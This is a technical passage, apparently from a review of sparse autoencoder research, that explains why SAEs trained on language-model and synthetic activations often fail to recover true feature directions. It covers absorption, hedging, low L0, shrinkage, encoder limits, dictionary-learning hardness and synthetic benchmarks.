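The error is 0.10 at the parent's true direction, $\theta=0$, and reaches its minimum of about 0.07 at 17 degrees. Swapping the two percentages moves the minimum to 40 degrees, where the error is 0.05, compared with 0.30 at the true direction. The objective favors the wrong direction in both cases, but a recovery score would detect only the second. An atom 17 degrees away has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction and passes the usual thresholds, while one 40 degrees away has a cosine of 0.76 and fails.

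Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on two features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one correctly, and the decoder's bias included the other at its average strength. When they were positively correlated but not in a strict hierarchy, a strong L1 penalty kept the latent from mixing them, because a mixed latent is active more often. When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the other feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

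Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff. Their small inner dictionaries discourage absorption but hedge more, because each is itself a very narrow SAE.

To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs already trained on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old atom contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old atom should move along the direction of the new one. They measured this movement, subtracted the amount expected from random new atoms, and compared the result with the movement in a copy trained on the same tokens without the extra latents. They found indirect evidence of hedging at every SAE size they tested, up to 65,536 latents, though the effect was much larger in SAEs with fewer than about 4,000.

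### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature makes a similar mistake if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on activations generated from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' occurrences were correlated, and an average of 11 were active at once. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, its latents mixed correlated features together, and its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a hand-built SAE with the true directions and the same L0.

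They also tested a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average. They initialised an SAE at the true feature directions and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from those directions. Four of the features were correlated only with the fifth, and each of their latents acquired a component of the fifth feature but none of the other three. An L0 just 10% below the true average was therefore enough to corrupt the dictionary.

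A proof in the paper explains the drift. Suppose an SAE has the true atoms, and on some inputs features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $a_i$ and $a_j$, but only latent $i$ is active. Tilting atom $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds a little of the missing feature to the reconstruction, which reduces the squared error by about $2\varepsilon a_i a_j$. On other inputs the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than this reduction when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum.

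The theorem requires only that the features sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated. In the five-feature experiments, however, the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero and became negative when the correlation was negative. This is probably because the theorem covers SAEs without biases. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

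Mixing can sometimes remove the error altogether. In the paper's worked example, 40% of inputs contain only the first of two features, 40% contain both, and the SAE may use only one of its two latents at a time. The true atoms give a loss of 0.4. Tilting the first atom about 34 degrees towards the second feature reduces the loss to 0.154. Leaving the first atom alone and placing the second halfway between the features would reduce it to zero, because every input would then lie along one of the atoms.

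Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a method that always found the true dictionary would score worse on such a plot than methods that mix features, at every L0 below the true L0.

Nobody can build the hand-made SAE for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Atoms should be less perpendicular to one another if many of them contain a piece of the same feature. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between atoms was lowest at the true L0. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same measure pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to the value at which small groups of latents best predicted labelled concepts. The curves are sometimes flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one.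 Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If their estimate is roughly right, a feature's absence from one of those SAEs is poor evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### True atoms with the wrong strengths

An objective can have a minimum at the true directions and still produce the wrong code. The simplest case is shrinkage from an L1 penalty. For a single feature of strength $a$, $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is minimised at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative.

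*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that strengths can also shrink without a penalty. It studies SAEs that have no biases and use the same weights to encode and decode. It proves that the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. In its first example, three features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is $(0.5,0.2)$, and an SAE with the true atoms returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the weakest feature now appears strongest and the third appears absent. Neither the objective nor the optimizer could have prevented this, because a strength of 1.0 up and 0.8 down gives the same activation as 0.2 up alone.

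The second example is the clock face, with strengths of 0.7 for tennis, 0.5 for French and 0.3 for arithmetic. An SAE with the true atoms returns 0.3 for tennis and zero for the other two, which leaves a squared reconstruction error of 0.03. The theorem's claim is too strong here because it allows the SAE to have spare latents. With just one spare, an SAE could point its four latents up, down, left and right and reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly. On data with several active features, the true directions therefore score worse on the objective, so the objective is again the cause of the failure.

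Two further theorems are more encouraging for very sparse features. If almost every non-zero activation has only one active feature, and no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true directions minimise the loss and give the correct feature strengths. This solution is also unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation dimensions where many features overlap. A related weighting on Pythia-160M raised a language model's accuracy at predicting latents' activity from short descriptions by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers, though this score does not measure recovery of the true directions.

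### When training stops short

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data with 50 features also provide a fairly clean case of an optimizer failing. They started one SAE with an L0 of 2, raised the L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for another 5,000. The true directions reconstruct the data almost perfectly at the correct L0, but the SAE still had many mixed latents at the end. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 on the same schedule learned the true features. The low starting L0 had apparently led the first SAE into a poor solution that it could not leave, at least within 5,000 steps.

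A two-feature example shows what such a solution can look like. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take two features with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur together, and a TopK SAE that may use one of its two latents at a time. Call the features tennis and French, and let the weights be

$$\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

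The first latent has an activation of 1 on both a tennis text and a French text, and both reconstructions are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The second latent is dead, so it is never active. The squared error is ½ for each text, which gives a total loss of 1, while the true dictionary has a loss of 0.

These weights are a partial minimum, meaning that changing the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, and neither can changing the encoder alone as long as each latent stays active for the same features. Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima are common. If an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent is active for two or more of them, a partial minimum exists with that division and a positive loss. The theorem uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature.

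However, gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, so a partial minimum need not trap it, and Tang and colleagues do not prove where it ends up. In the two-feature example, no small joint change reduces the loss, because the first latent still takes the only active slot on both texts, and a single atom cannot reconstruct two perpendicular directions with a total error below 1. But the first latent can turn towards tennis without increasing the loss, which stays at 1 because the error on tennis falls by as much as the error on French rises. Once the latent points at tennis alone, it no longer activates on French texts, and the second latent can take them over. Random variation between batches of training data could in principle move an SAE along this path and out of the partial minimum.

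Tang and colleagues also attribute absorption to partial minima, since a hierarchy of concepts makes it easy for an encoder to separate one subconcept from the rest. If absorption were only a partial minimum, a better optimizer would remove it. But where absorption lowers the loss, as in the explanation based on counting latents, a better optimizer would produce more of it.

In theory, for the simplest case of two nested features, the best solution of the exact sparse-coding problem merges them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether trained SAEs reach such merged solutions. The data had 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, with about 8 active at once when no features were nested. In some versions, pairs of features formed a parent and a child. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs in ten settings and found no merged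 pair and no fully recovered dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In a typical run, the median cosine between a true direction and its closest atom was between 0.5 and 0.7.

Training for twice as long at the best penalty setting raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as researchers normally do, reached the same plateau about 64 times faster. Another 3,300 SAEs trained this way, across all 165 combinations of penalty, dictionary size and nesting, also showed no full recovery and no merging. Doubling the number of latents had the largest effect, but even then only 3.6% of the features on average had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.95.

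Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the minimum of the sparse-coding objective. The cause may be the optimizer, or an SAE may be unable to express that minimum. With 8 active features in 64 dimensions, the dot product with each absent feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the true strengths lie between 1 and 2. On a typical input, about eight absent features would therefore have dot products above 1, as many as are present. A one-step encoder with the true feature directions would return a badly wrong code. Separating the two causes would require finding the best one-step encoder for the true directions and comparing its loss with that of the trained SAEs.

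### Reviving dead latents

Dead latents show that an SAE is not using its full capacity, and their number depends heavily on the data. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs have almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The paper traces much of this to outliers in the activations, which can leave latents dead before training starts. A single measure of the outliers predicted the initial share of dead latents well across 454 combinations of model and layer. In a TopK SAE, some of these latents revive during training as the latents that outrank them shrink.

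A common remedy is resampling, in which researchers periodically reset dead latents to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In the two-feature example, suppose they point the second latent at tennis and make its reading there slightly higher than the first latent's. The second latent then replaces the first as the active latent on tennis texts. The first is now active only on French texts, so its atom turns to the French direction, and the loss falls from 1 to 0. Another remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, but this does not always work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found many latents that were almost never active in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at a low L0 despite such a loss, which suggests that training had settled into poor local minima.

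Resampling also allows a partial version of the loss comparison on real models. If another training procedure finds a lower loss for the same kind of SAE on the same data, the first procedure had not reached the minimum, whatever the true features are. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling lowered the final loss. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its modified procedure reconstructs activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B better than standard training at the same L0. Standard training can therefore be improved, but these results do not show that the improved SAEs are closer to the true features, since absorption and hedging also reduce the loss.

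### Anchoring some of the features

Feature anchoring, which Tang and colleagues propose, changes the objective instead. It assumes that the researcher already knows a few feature directions. An extra term in the loss ties the first $r$ latents to them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\left(\|\mathbf{w}_i-\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i\|_2^2+\|\mathbf{d}_i-\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i\|_2^2\right),$$

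where $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_i$ is a known direction, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its atom. The hope is that fixing some of the features leaves fewer wrong ways to represent the others. Because the method supplies part of the answer, only the features without anchors can count as discoveries. On synthetic data Tang and colleagues scored those features separately, and most types of SAE recovered somewhat more of them.

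For real data, Tang and colleagues needed a substitute for the true directions. Using CLIP image representations, they averaged the activations for each of 1,000 image classes and used 30 of these averages as anchors. The share of class averages that matched an atom with a cosine above 0.95 rose from zero to about 24%. The improvement is large, but part of it may come from the choice of target. They did not subtract the overall average, so the class averages may share a large common component, and an atom anchored to one class could then also match several similar classes.

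### When the losses are equal

Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can also reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. Take tennis and French again, one at a time, but let the SAE use both latents at once. Give the latents the encoder vectors $(5,4)/9$ and $(4,5)/9$ and the atoms $(5,-4)$ and $(-4,5)$. A tennis text produces the latents 5/9 and 4/9, and

$$\tfrac59\,(5,-4)+\tfrac49\,(-4,5)=(1,0),$$

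which is exactly right. The French text works in the same way. Neither atom has a cosine of 0.8 with either true direction, yet the loss is zero, just as it is for the true dictionary.

This tie exists because the loss measures only reconstruction and the SAE can use more latents at a time than it needs. Limiting it to one latent at a time would rule out the wrong solution. An L1 penalty, with atoms fixed at length 1, would also break the tie, because the penalty for each text would be 6.4 under the wrong code instead of 1. In a real model, an L0 that is too high can create ties like this one, and an L0 that is too low gives the true dictionary a higher loss than a wrong one.

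Other ties come from the data, such as when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a reconstruction objective needs further assumptions to separate them. The sparsity term is one such assumption, but it can favour merging them instead. If tennis and French are perpendicular and always occur together at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for separate atoms and 1.41 for a merged atom. A TopK SAE that can activate more atoms than it needs has no such preference, so its starting weights can decide whether it merges them. The TopK loss is also tied for a parent and child when the child's atom tilts away from its parent.

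Two runs can look similar even when they resolve a tie differently. Ghosh and colleagues point out that matching latents by their encoder vectors can produce the same pairs as matching them by their atoms, even when the paired directions have only moderate cosines. Identical pairings are therefore weaker evidence that the runs agree than high cosines between the paired directions.

### What each architecture can isolate

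The loss comparison assumes that the SAE could represent the true solution if training found it. Whether it could depends on details of the architecture. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest synthetic test, TopK SAEs recovered almost every feature, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analyse which concepts each type of SAE can isolate. They look at the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For the latent to track a single concept, this region has to contain the activations for that concept and exclude the others. Its possible shapes therefore amount to an assumption about how the network arranges concepts:

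| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all the others |
| TopK | In a set of cones | Those that differ in angle and all vary in the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Around a point | Those that lie at a distance from one another |

The encoder of their new design, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from the activation to a learned point for each latent. It then converts these distances into a sparse code whose entries add up to 1, with the nearest points getting the largest values.

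A small example shows how the other types can fail. Suppose that activations for four concepts cluster around $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, and those for a fifth cluster around $(1,0)$. The fifth cluster lies inside the diamond formed by the other four, so no flat boundary can separate it from all of them, and no ReLU latent can be active for the fifth concept alone. A TopK encoder without biases can't isolate it either, because $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ lie in the same direction from the origin and always activate the same latents. A SpaDE latent centred on $(1,0)$ can isolate the fifth concept.

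Hindupur and colleagues trained all four types on clusters of this kind. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK scored moderately on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ suited all five. The other types could use more latents for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

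The pattern was similar on activations from trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On activations from the image model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE also had the latents that best matched single classes.

These experiments define a concept as a cluster, not as a direction with a varying strength. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the clusters at $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ could be the same feature at strengths 1 and 3, and a ReLU latent that is active on both would be correct. The flat boundary can also fail when the hypothesis is true, as it does for "about tennis" on the clock face. Hindupur and colleagues concentrated on concepts that exclude one another, as the object categories in photographs usually do. If a network adds feature directions,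 the activation for a French text about tennis may lie far from the typical activations for either feature. SpaDE's distance-based encoder could then make the opposite error and give the combination a latent of its own.

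## Locating the fault by replacing one part at a time

An SAE that fails on synthetic data may have learned the wrong dictionary atoms, or it may have good atoms and an encoder that reads them badly. Its loss depends on both the dictionary and the encoder, so comparing losses cannot separate these faults. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated them by replacing one part and keeping the other, and concluded that the dictionary is the main problem.

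### One pass or many

An SAE's encoder applies the same matrix multiplication and threshold to every activation. Researchers call this amortised inference, because training pays once for a general rule that is then cheap to apply. Classical sparse coding has no encoder. For each activation $\mathbf{x}$ it solves a new minimisation problem, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the atoms:

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1 .$$

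Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve it with an algorithm called FISTA, which in plain form works like this:

1. Set every latent to zero.
2. Rebuild the activation from the current code and subtract the result from the true activation, which leaves a remainder.
3. Take the dot product of the remainder with each atom, and change each latent by a fixed fraction of the result.
4. Move every latent towards zero by a small fixed amount, stopping at zero.
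5. Push the code a little further in the direction it has just moved, to speed things up, and return to step 2.

This usually takes 100 to 300 rounds. FISTA has no learned parameters, so given a dictionary it needs no training data.

Suppose the tennis direction is $(1,0)$, the badminton direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, and a text has tennis at strength 1 and no badminton. The dot products with the activation are 1 and 0.6, so an encoder that simply read them off would report badminton. Now run the algorithm with a fraction of ½ and $\lambda=0.1$, leaving out step 5. The first round gives 0.45 for tennis and 0.25 for badminton. After that, tennis accounts for so much of the activation that the remainder supports badminton too weakly to offset step 4. By the tenth round badminton is exactly zero, and tennis goes on to settle at 0.9. (The missing 0.1 is the usual shrinkage from the L1 penalty.)

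The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to compute the best code and has learned to do so. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder is not flexible enough. Suppose a ReLU encoder without offsets always returned the right strengths for one or two active features, such as French and tennis. When French occurs alone, the tennis latent's reading before the ReLU must be zero or less. When both occur, their contributions to that reading add up, and the tennis latent must still show the right strength, so French must contribute exactly zero. The same holds for every pair of features.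 With $m$ features, the table of readings therefore has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which gives it rank $m$. But the readings are all computed from an activation with only $n<m$ dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed $n$.

The halved strengths on the clock face are an example of this. But the theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, and an encoder might still do well on typical ones.

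### The data and the four pairings

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random feature directions, with more features than dimensions. In the main comparison, the total number of features ranged from 50 to 10,000, and ten were active at a time. Each active feature's strength was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether the first feature's strength exceeded ½.

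The training data left out some combinations of features. Whenever the first feature was active in training, the nine other active features came from the first half of the list, but in the hardest test they came from the second half. A method that had learned to detect the first feature partly from the features that usually accompanied it would fail that test.

The experiment pairs different dictionaries with different ways of computing the code. The oracle baseline uses the true directions, which shows how well the task can be done when they are known. Classical dictionary learning alternates between running FISTA and adjusting the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. The last column of the table gives approximate correlations between the latents and the true strengths, after matching each latent to one feature. A score of 1 would mean perfect recovery apart from order and scale.

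| Arm | Dictionary | Code | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Classical dictionary learning | Learned by alternation | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 at smaller sizes, 0.3 at 10,000 features |
| SAE | Learned with the encoder | One pass | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE, encoder replaced | Taken from the SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |

The oracle scores 0.95 on familiar combinations. On the withheld ones, the paper reports a correlation of at least 0.83 and an accuracy of about 0.97. It calls this recovery near-perfect, which describes the accuracy better than the correlation. The oracle learns nothing from the training set, so memorising the familiar combinations cannot explain the lower correlation. The drop may come from how the score is calculated, because almost half the features never occur in the withheld-combination test, and a feature that never varies cannot correlate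 with anything.

### What the replacements changed

The bottom two rows of the table differ only in how they compute the code, and they score about the same. The oracle and the SAE with its encoder replaced both use FISTA, but the oracle has the true directions and does far better. On this evidence, the dictionary is the main fault. If every atom mixes tennis with French, a better search cannot find a tennis latent, because the dictionary doesn't contain one.

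At 5,000 features, the learned atoms had average cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents on a typical input, and about one of them was correct. A TopK SAE activated ten latents, which was the right number, but usually all of them were wrong.

Replacing the encoder did help a little, though. The main text reports no meaningful gain, but the appendix describes consistent improvements over the original SAEs, especially on withheld combinations. Part of the difference is due to the choice of $\lambda$. With a better value than the one used in the main comparison, FISTA raised the correlation at 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, closing roughly a fifth of the gap to the oracle.

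TopK SAEs with 100 features are a clearer exception. Their atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with those atoms reached a correlation of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. The TopK encoder itself got only about half of its active latents right. Much of the fault here seems to lie in the encoder, so the finding that the dictionary is at fault depends on the type of SAE and the size of the problem. Classical dictionary learning that started from the TopK atoms raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds, while it needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94 from random atoms.

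A good dictionary can improve accuracy on the withheld combinations. With up to 500 features, a classifier trained on codes from classical dictionary learning was right on 92% of them, against 83% for a linear probe on the activations. At larger sizes, it did worse than the probe. A classifier trained on SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

Classical learning may have collapsed at 10,000 features because it had too few examples of each one. Every problem size had 5,000 training activations with ten active features each, so each of the 10,000 features appeared only about five times. In a separate test with 100 features, 100 activations gave each feature about ten appearances, and classical learning reached a correlation of only about 0.5. With 1,000 activations it reached 0.98. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report this test only for 100 features, so it is unclear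 whether more data would also have helped at 10,000. In the same test, the ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data. Since classical learning succeeded on far fewer examples, the data contained enough information about those 100 directions, and the SAEs' failure must come from how they learn.

### How this fits with a gap in the encoder

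Two years earlier, O'Neill and colleagues had located a fault in the encoder, both in theory and by experiment. Their experiment used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When they fixed the dictionary at the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising each code separately scored highest.

This result is compatible with the later one, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two experiments tested different combinations of encoder and dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder but kept a bad dictionary, whereas O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on a perfect one. When O'Neill and colleagues also made their methods learn the dictionary, optimising each code on the SAE's atoms did about as well as using the SAE's own encoder, and sparse coding that learned its own dictionary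 did more than 10% better. Both studies therefore found that better inference helps much more once the atoms are roughly right, so a researcher who replaces only the encoder and sees no gain cannot conclude that the original encoder is good.

A more flexible encoder also solves only part of the problem. In a three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. It then recovered the strengths almost perfectly on combinations from the training data, but treated the withheld combination as if it were one of them. FISTA cannot make this mistake because it doesn't apply a learned rule.

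Replacing the encoder after training does not rule out the possibility that its errors spoiled the dictionary during training. Each update to the atoms depends on the current code. If the encoder activates the badminton atom on tennis texts, training adjusts that atom to help reconstruct tennis, and it stays wrong after FISTA replaces the encoder.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and refines each code repeatedly during training, so that overlapping latents compete to explain the same part of the activation. When they removed the competition, the learned directions got worse as the features overlapped more. On synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the full method recovered the dictionary better than the SAEs they compared it with.

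BeFOND also changes how the atoms learn. With ordinary gradient descent and the same error, the average update to an atom is about 100 times smaller for a feature that occurs in one text in 10,000 than for one that occurs in one text in 100. BeFOND corrects for this, so we can't credit its overall advantage to better inference alone. Another method in the same study refined each code repeatedly but updated the atoms with a standard optimiser. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.685 at changing one attribute without disturbing others, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.827 for BeFOND.

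### The same methods on language models

Nobody can run the oracle arm on a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification data sets, with labels such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review.

| Model | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
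| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

Classical learning beats the raw activations by 0.17 percentage points on both models, or about two texts in a thousand. On Gemma-2-2B, it beats the SAE by 1.2 points, and the advantage appears on all eight data sets. But classical learning changes both the dictionary and the way of computing codes, so these scores don't show which change helped. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than is usual for SAEs.

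Classification accuracy is a poor measure of whether the atoms are right. A classifier can combine many wrong latents into a correct answer, and even tests on a single latent can miss large changes in the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues found that single-latent classification on Gemma-2-2B was about as accurate with an SAE trained on 5 million tokens as with one trained on 500 million, although few latents in the two SAEs closely matched. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also withheld no combinations of concepts in their tests, and they found no public benchmark of natural text that withholds them. The failure that motivated the synthetic experiment therefore remains untested on real models.

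Researchers can at least replace the encoder of an SAE trained on a real model. Vafaii and colleagues report that Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) did this with mixed results. Refining the codes of BatchTopK SAEs improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents predicted concepts. On Pythia-160M, better inference made the latents more selective and generally improved interventions. O'Neill and colleagues had trained whole new dictionaries on GPT-2. They found that short descriptions predicted the latents of an encoder with a hidden layer much better than those of a standard SAE (a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6). Another of their methods, which solved each input separately, did no better than the SAE, perhaps because they had not tuned it well.

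### Solving with the answer and learning the answer

The oracle shows that the synthetic activations contain enough information to find the codes, given the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as proof that the problem is solvable. But learning the dictionary can be hard even when finding the codes is trivial.

The clearest case has no superposition. If there are as many features as dimensions and their directions are linearly independent, an oracle with the true dictionary can always compute the codes by inverting a matrix. Yet *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is NP-hard even in this case. Under a widely believed conjecture about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee codes within even a large factor of the best sparsity.

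*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It also proposes a practical algorithm, but guarantees only that the algorithm converges to stationary points, where no small change to the solution gives an immediate improvement. The algorithm may therefore not find the true dictionary.

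These proofs concern the hardest possible data sets, and data from random sparse codes can be much easier. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm that provably learns a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions in a reasonable time. It first compares pairs of activations. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, two activations with no feature in common have a dot product close to zero, so a large dot product shows that they share a feature. The algorithm uses these links to group the activations that contain the same feature, and an activation can belong to several groups. The activations in the tennis group vary most along the tennis direction, which the algorithm takes as the atom.

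The guarantee has a price. For $m$ features, $k$ of them active, in $n$ dimensions, the algorithm needs at most about

$$k \lesssim \frac{\sqrt n}{\mu\log n} \quad\text{active features and}\quad N \sim \frac{m^2}{k^2}\log m + mk^2\log m \quad\text{activations,}$$

where no two directions have a cosine above $\mu/\sqrt n$, and both formulas leave out constants and smaller terms. With $\mu=1$, a layer 4,096 wide allows about eight active features. For 10,000 features with ten active, the second formula gives about 18 million activations, compared with the 5,000 in the synthetic experiment. Other algorithms may need far fewer, but the comparison shows how little the oracle's success says about the data needed for learning.

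Later work relaxed the limit on active features. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows nearly as many active features as dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, for certain dictionaries, but its algorithm is slower than polynomial time. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov, 2022) achieves similar sparsity in polynomial time for dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, in high enough dimensions. A lack of fast algorithms is therefore not the whole obstacle.

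The assumptions about the data are harder to meet. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) observes that earlier polynomial-time guarantees for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions depend on strong assumptions about the strengths and about which features occur together. The 2013 theorem, for example, requires that active strengths average zero but are never close to zero, so it doesn't cover the strengths between 0 and 1 in the synthetic experiment. It also requires that any three features occur together at no more than a constant multiple of the rate expected by chance. Hierarchical features fit this condition poorly. If 1% of texts concern sport and 0.1% concern racket sports, then tennis, which implies both, occurs with them 100,000 times as often as it would by chance.

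## Benchmarks built from known features

Theorems about dictionary learning rest on assumptions that realistic data rarely meet, so researchers also test SAEs on activations they make themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few of them for each input and give the SAE only the sums. The linear representation hypothesis is then true by construction, so if the SAE misses the directions, one of the other five conditions for a successful search must have failed.

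*SynthSAEBench*, the most elaborate of these benchmarks, calls this a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data that fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a language model. A good score shows only that the method works on data of that kind. A bad score makes failed searches on real models less informative, though it is not evidence that language models do store features as directions. For example, suppose an SAE misses 90% of features that are directions and all features that are not. A miss on a real model then multiplies the odds that the feature is not a direction by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

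### Making and scoring the data

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector of length 1 for each feature. Some researchers then push apart any directions that lie too close together.
2. For each input, decide at random which features are active.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results.

After training, a researcher can measure recovery at a chosen threshold or average the best matches. With either score, one atom can match several features, so some benchmarks pair each atom with a different feature before averaging. A researcher can also ignore the directions and check whether a latent is active on the right inputs.

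An average best match means little until we know what random atoms would score. If a random atom exceeds a cosine of $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the best of $N$ random atoms stays below $x$ with probability

$$\big(1-q(x)\big)^N .$$

In 100 dimensions, a random atom has a cosine above 0.34 with a given feature about once in 4,000 tries. The probability that none of 3,200 random atoms exceeds that value is $(1-1/4000)^{3200}\approx0.45$, so more than half of all features would have a match above 0.34 by chance. The average best match is about 0.35. For 16,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average best match is about 0.15, because random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular.

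### A crowded test

Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 feature directions into 100 dimensions to make the test about as crowded as the dictionaries researchers use in practice. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, so each input had 20 active features on average, with strengths around 1. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the correct values for these data.

TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions at a threshold of 0.8. BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these last three types explained roughly 67% of the variance or more, which many researchers would consider fairly good reconstruction.

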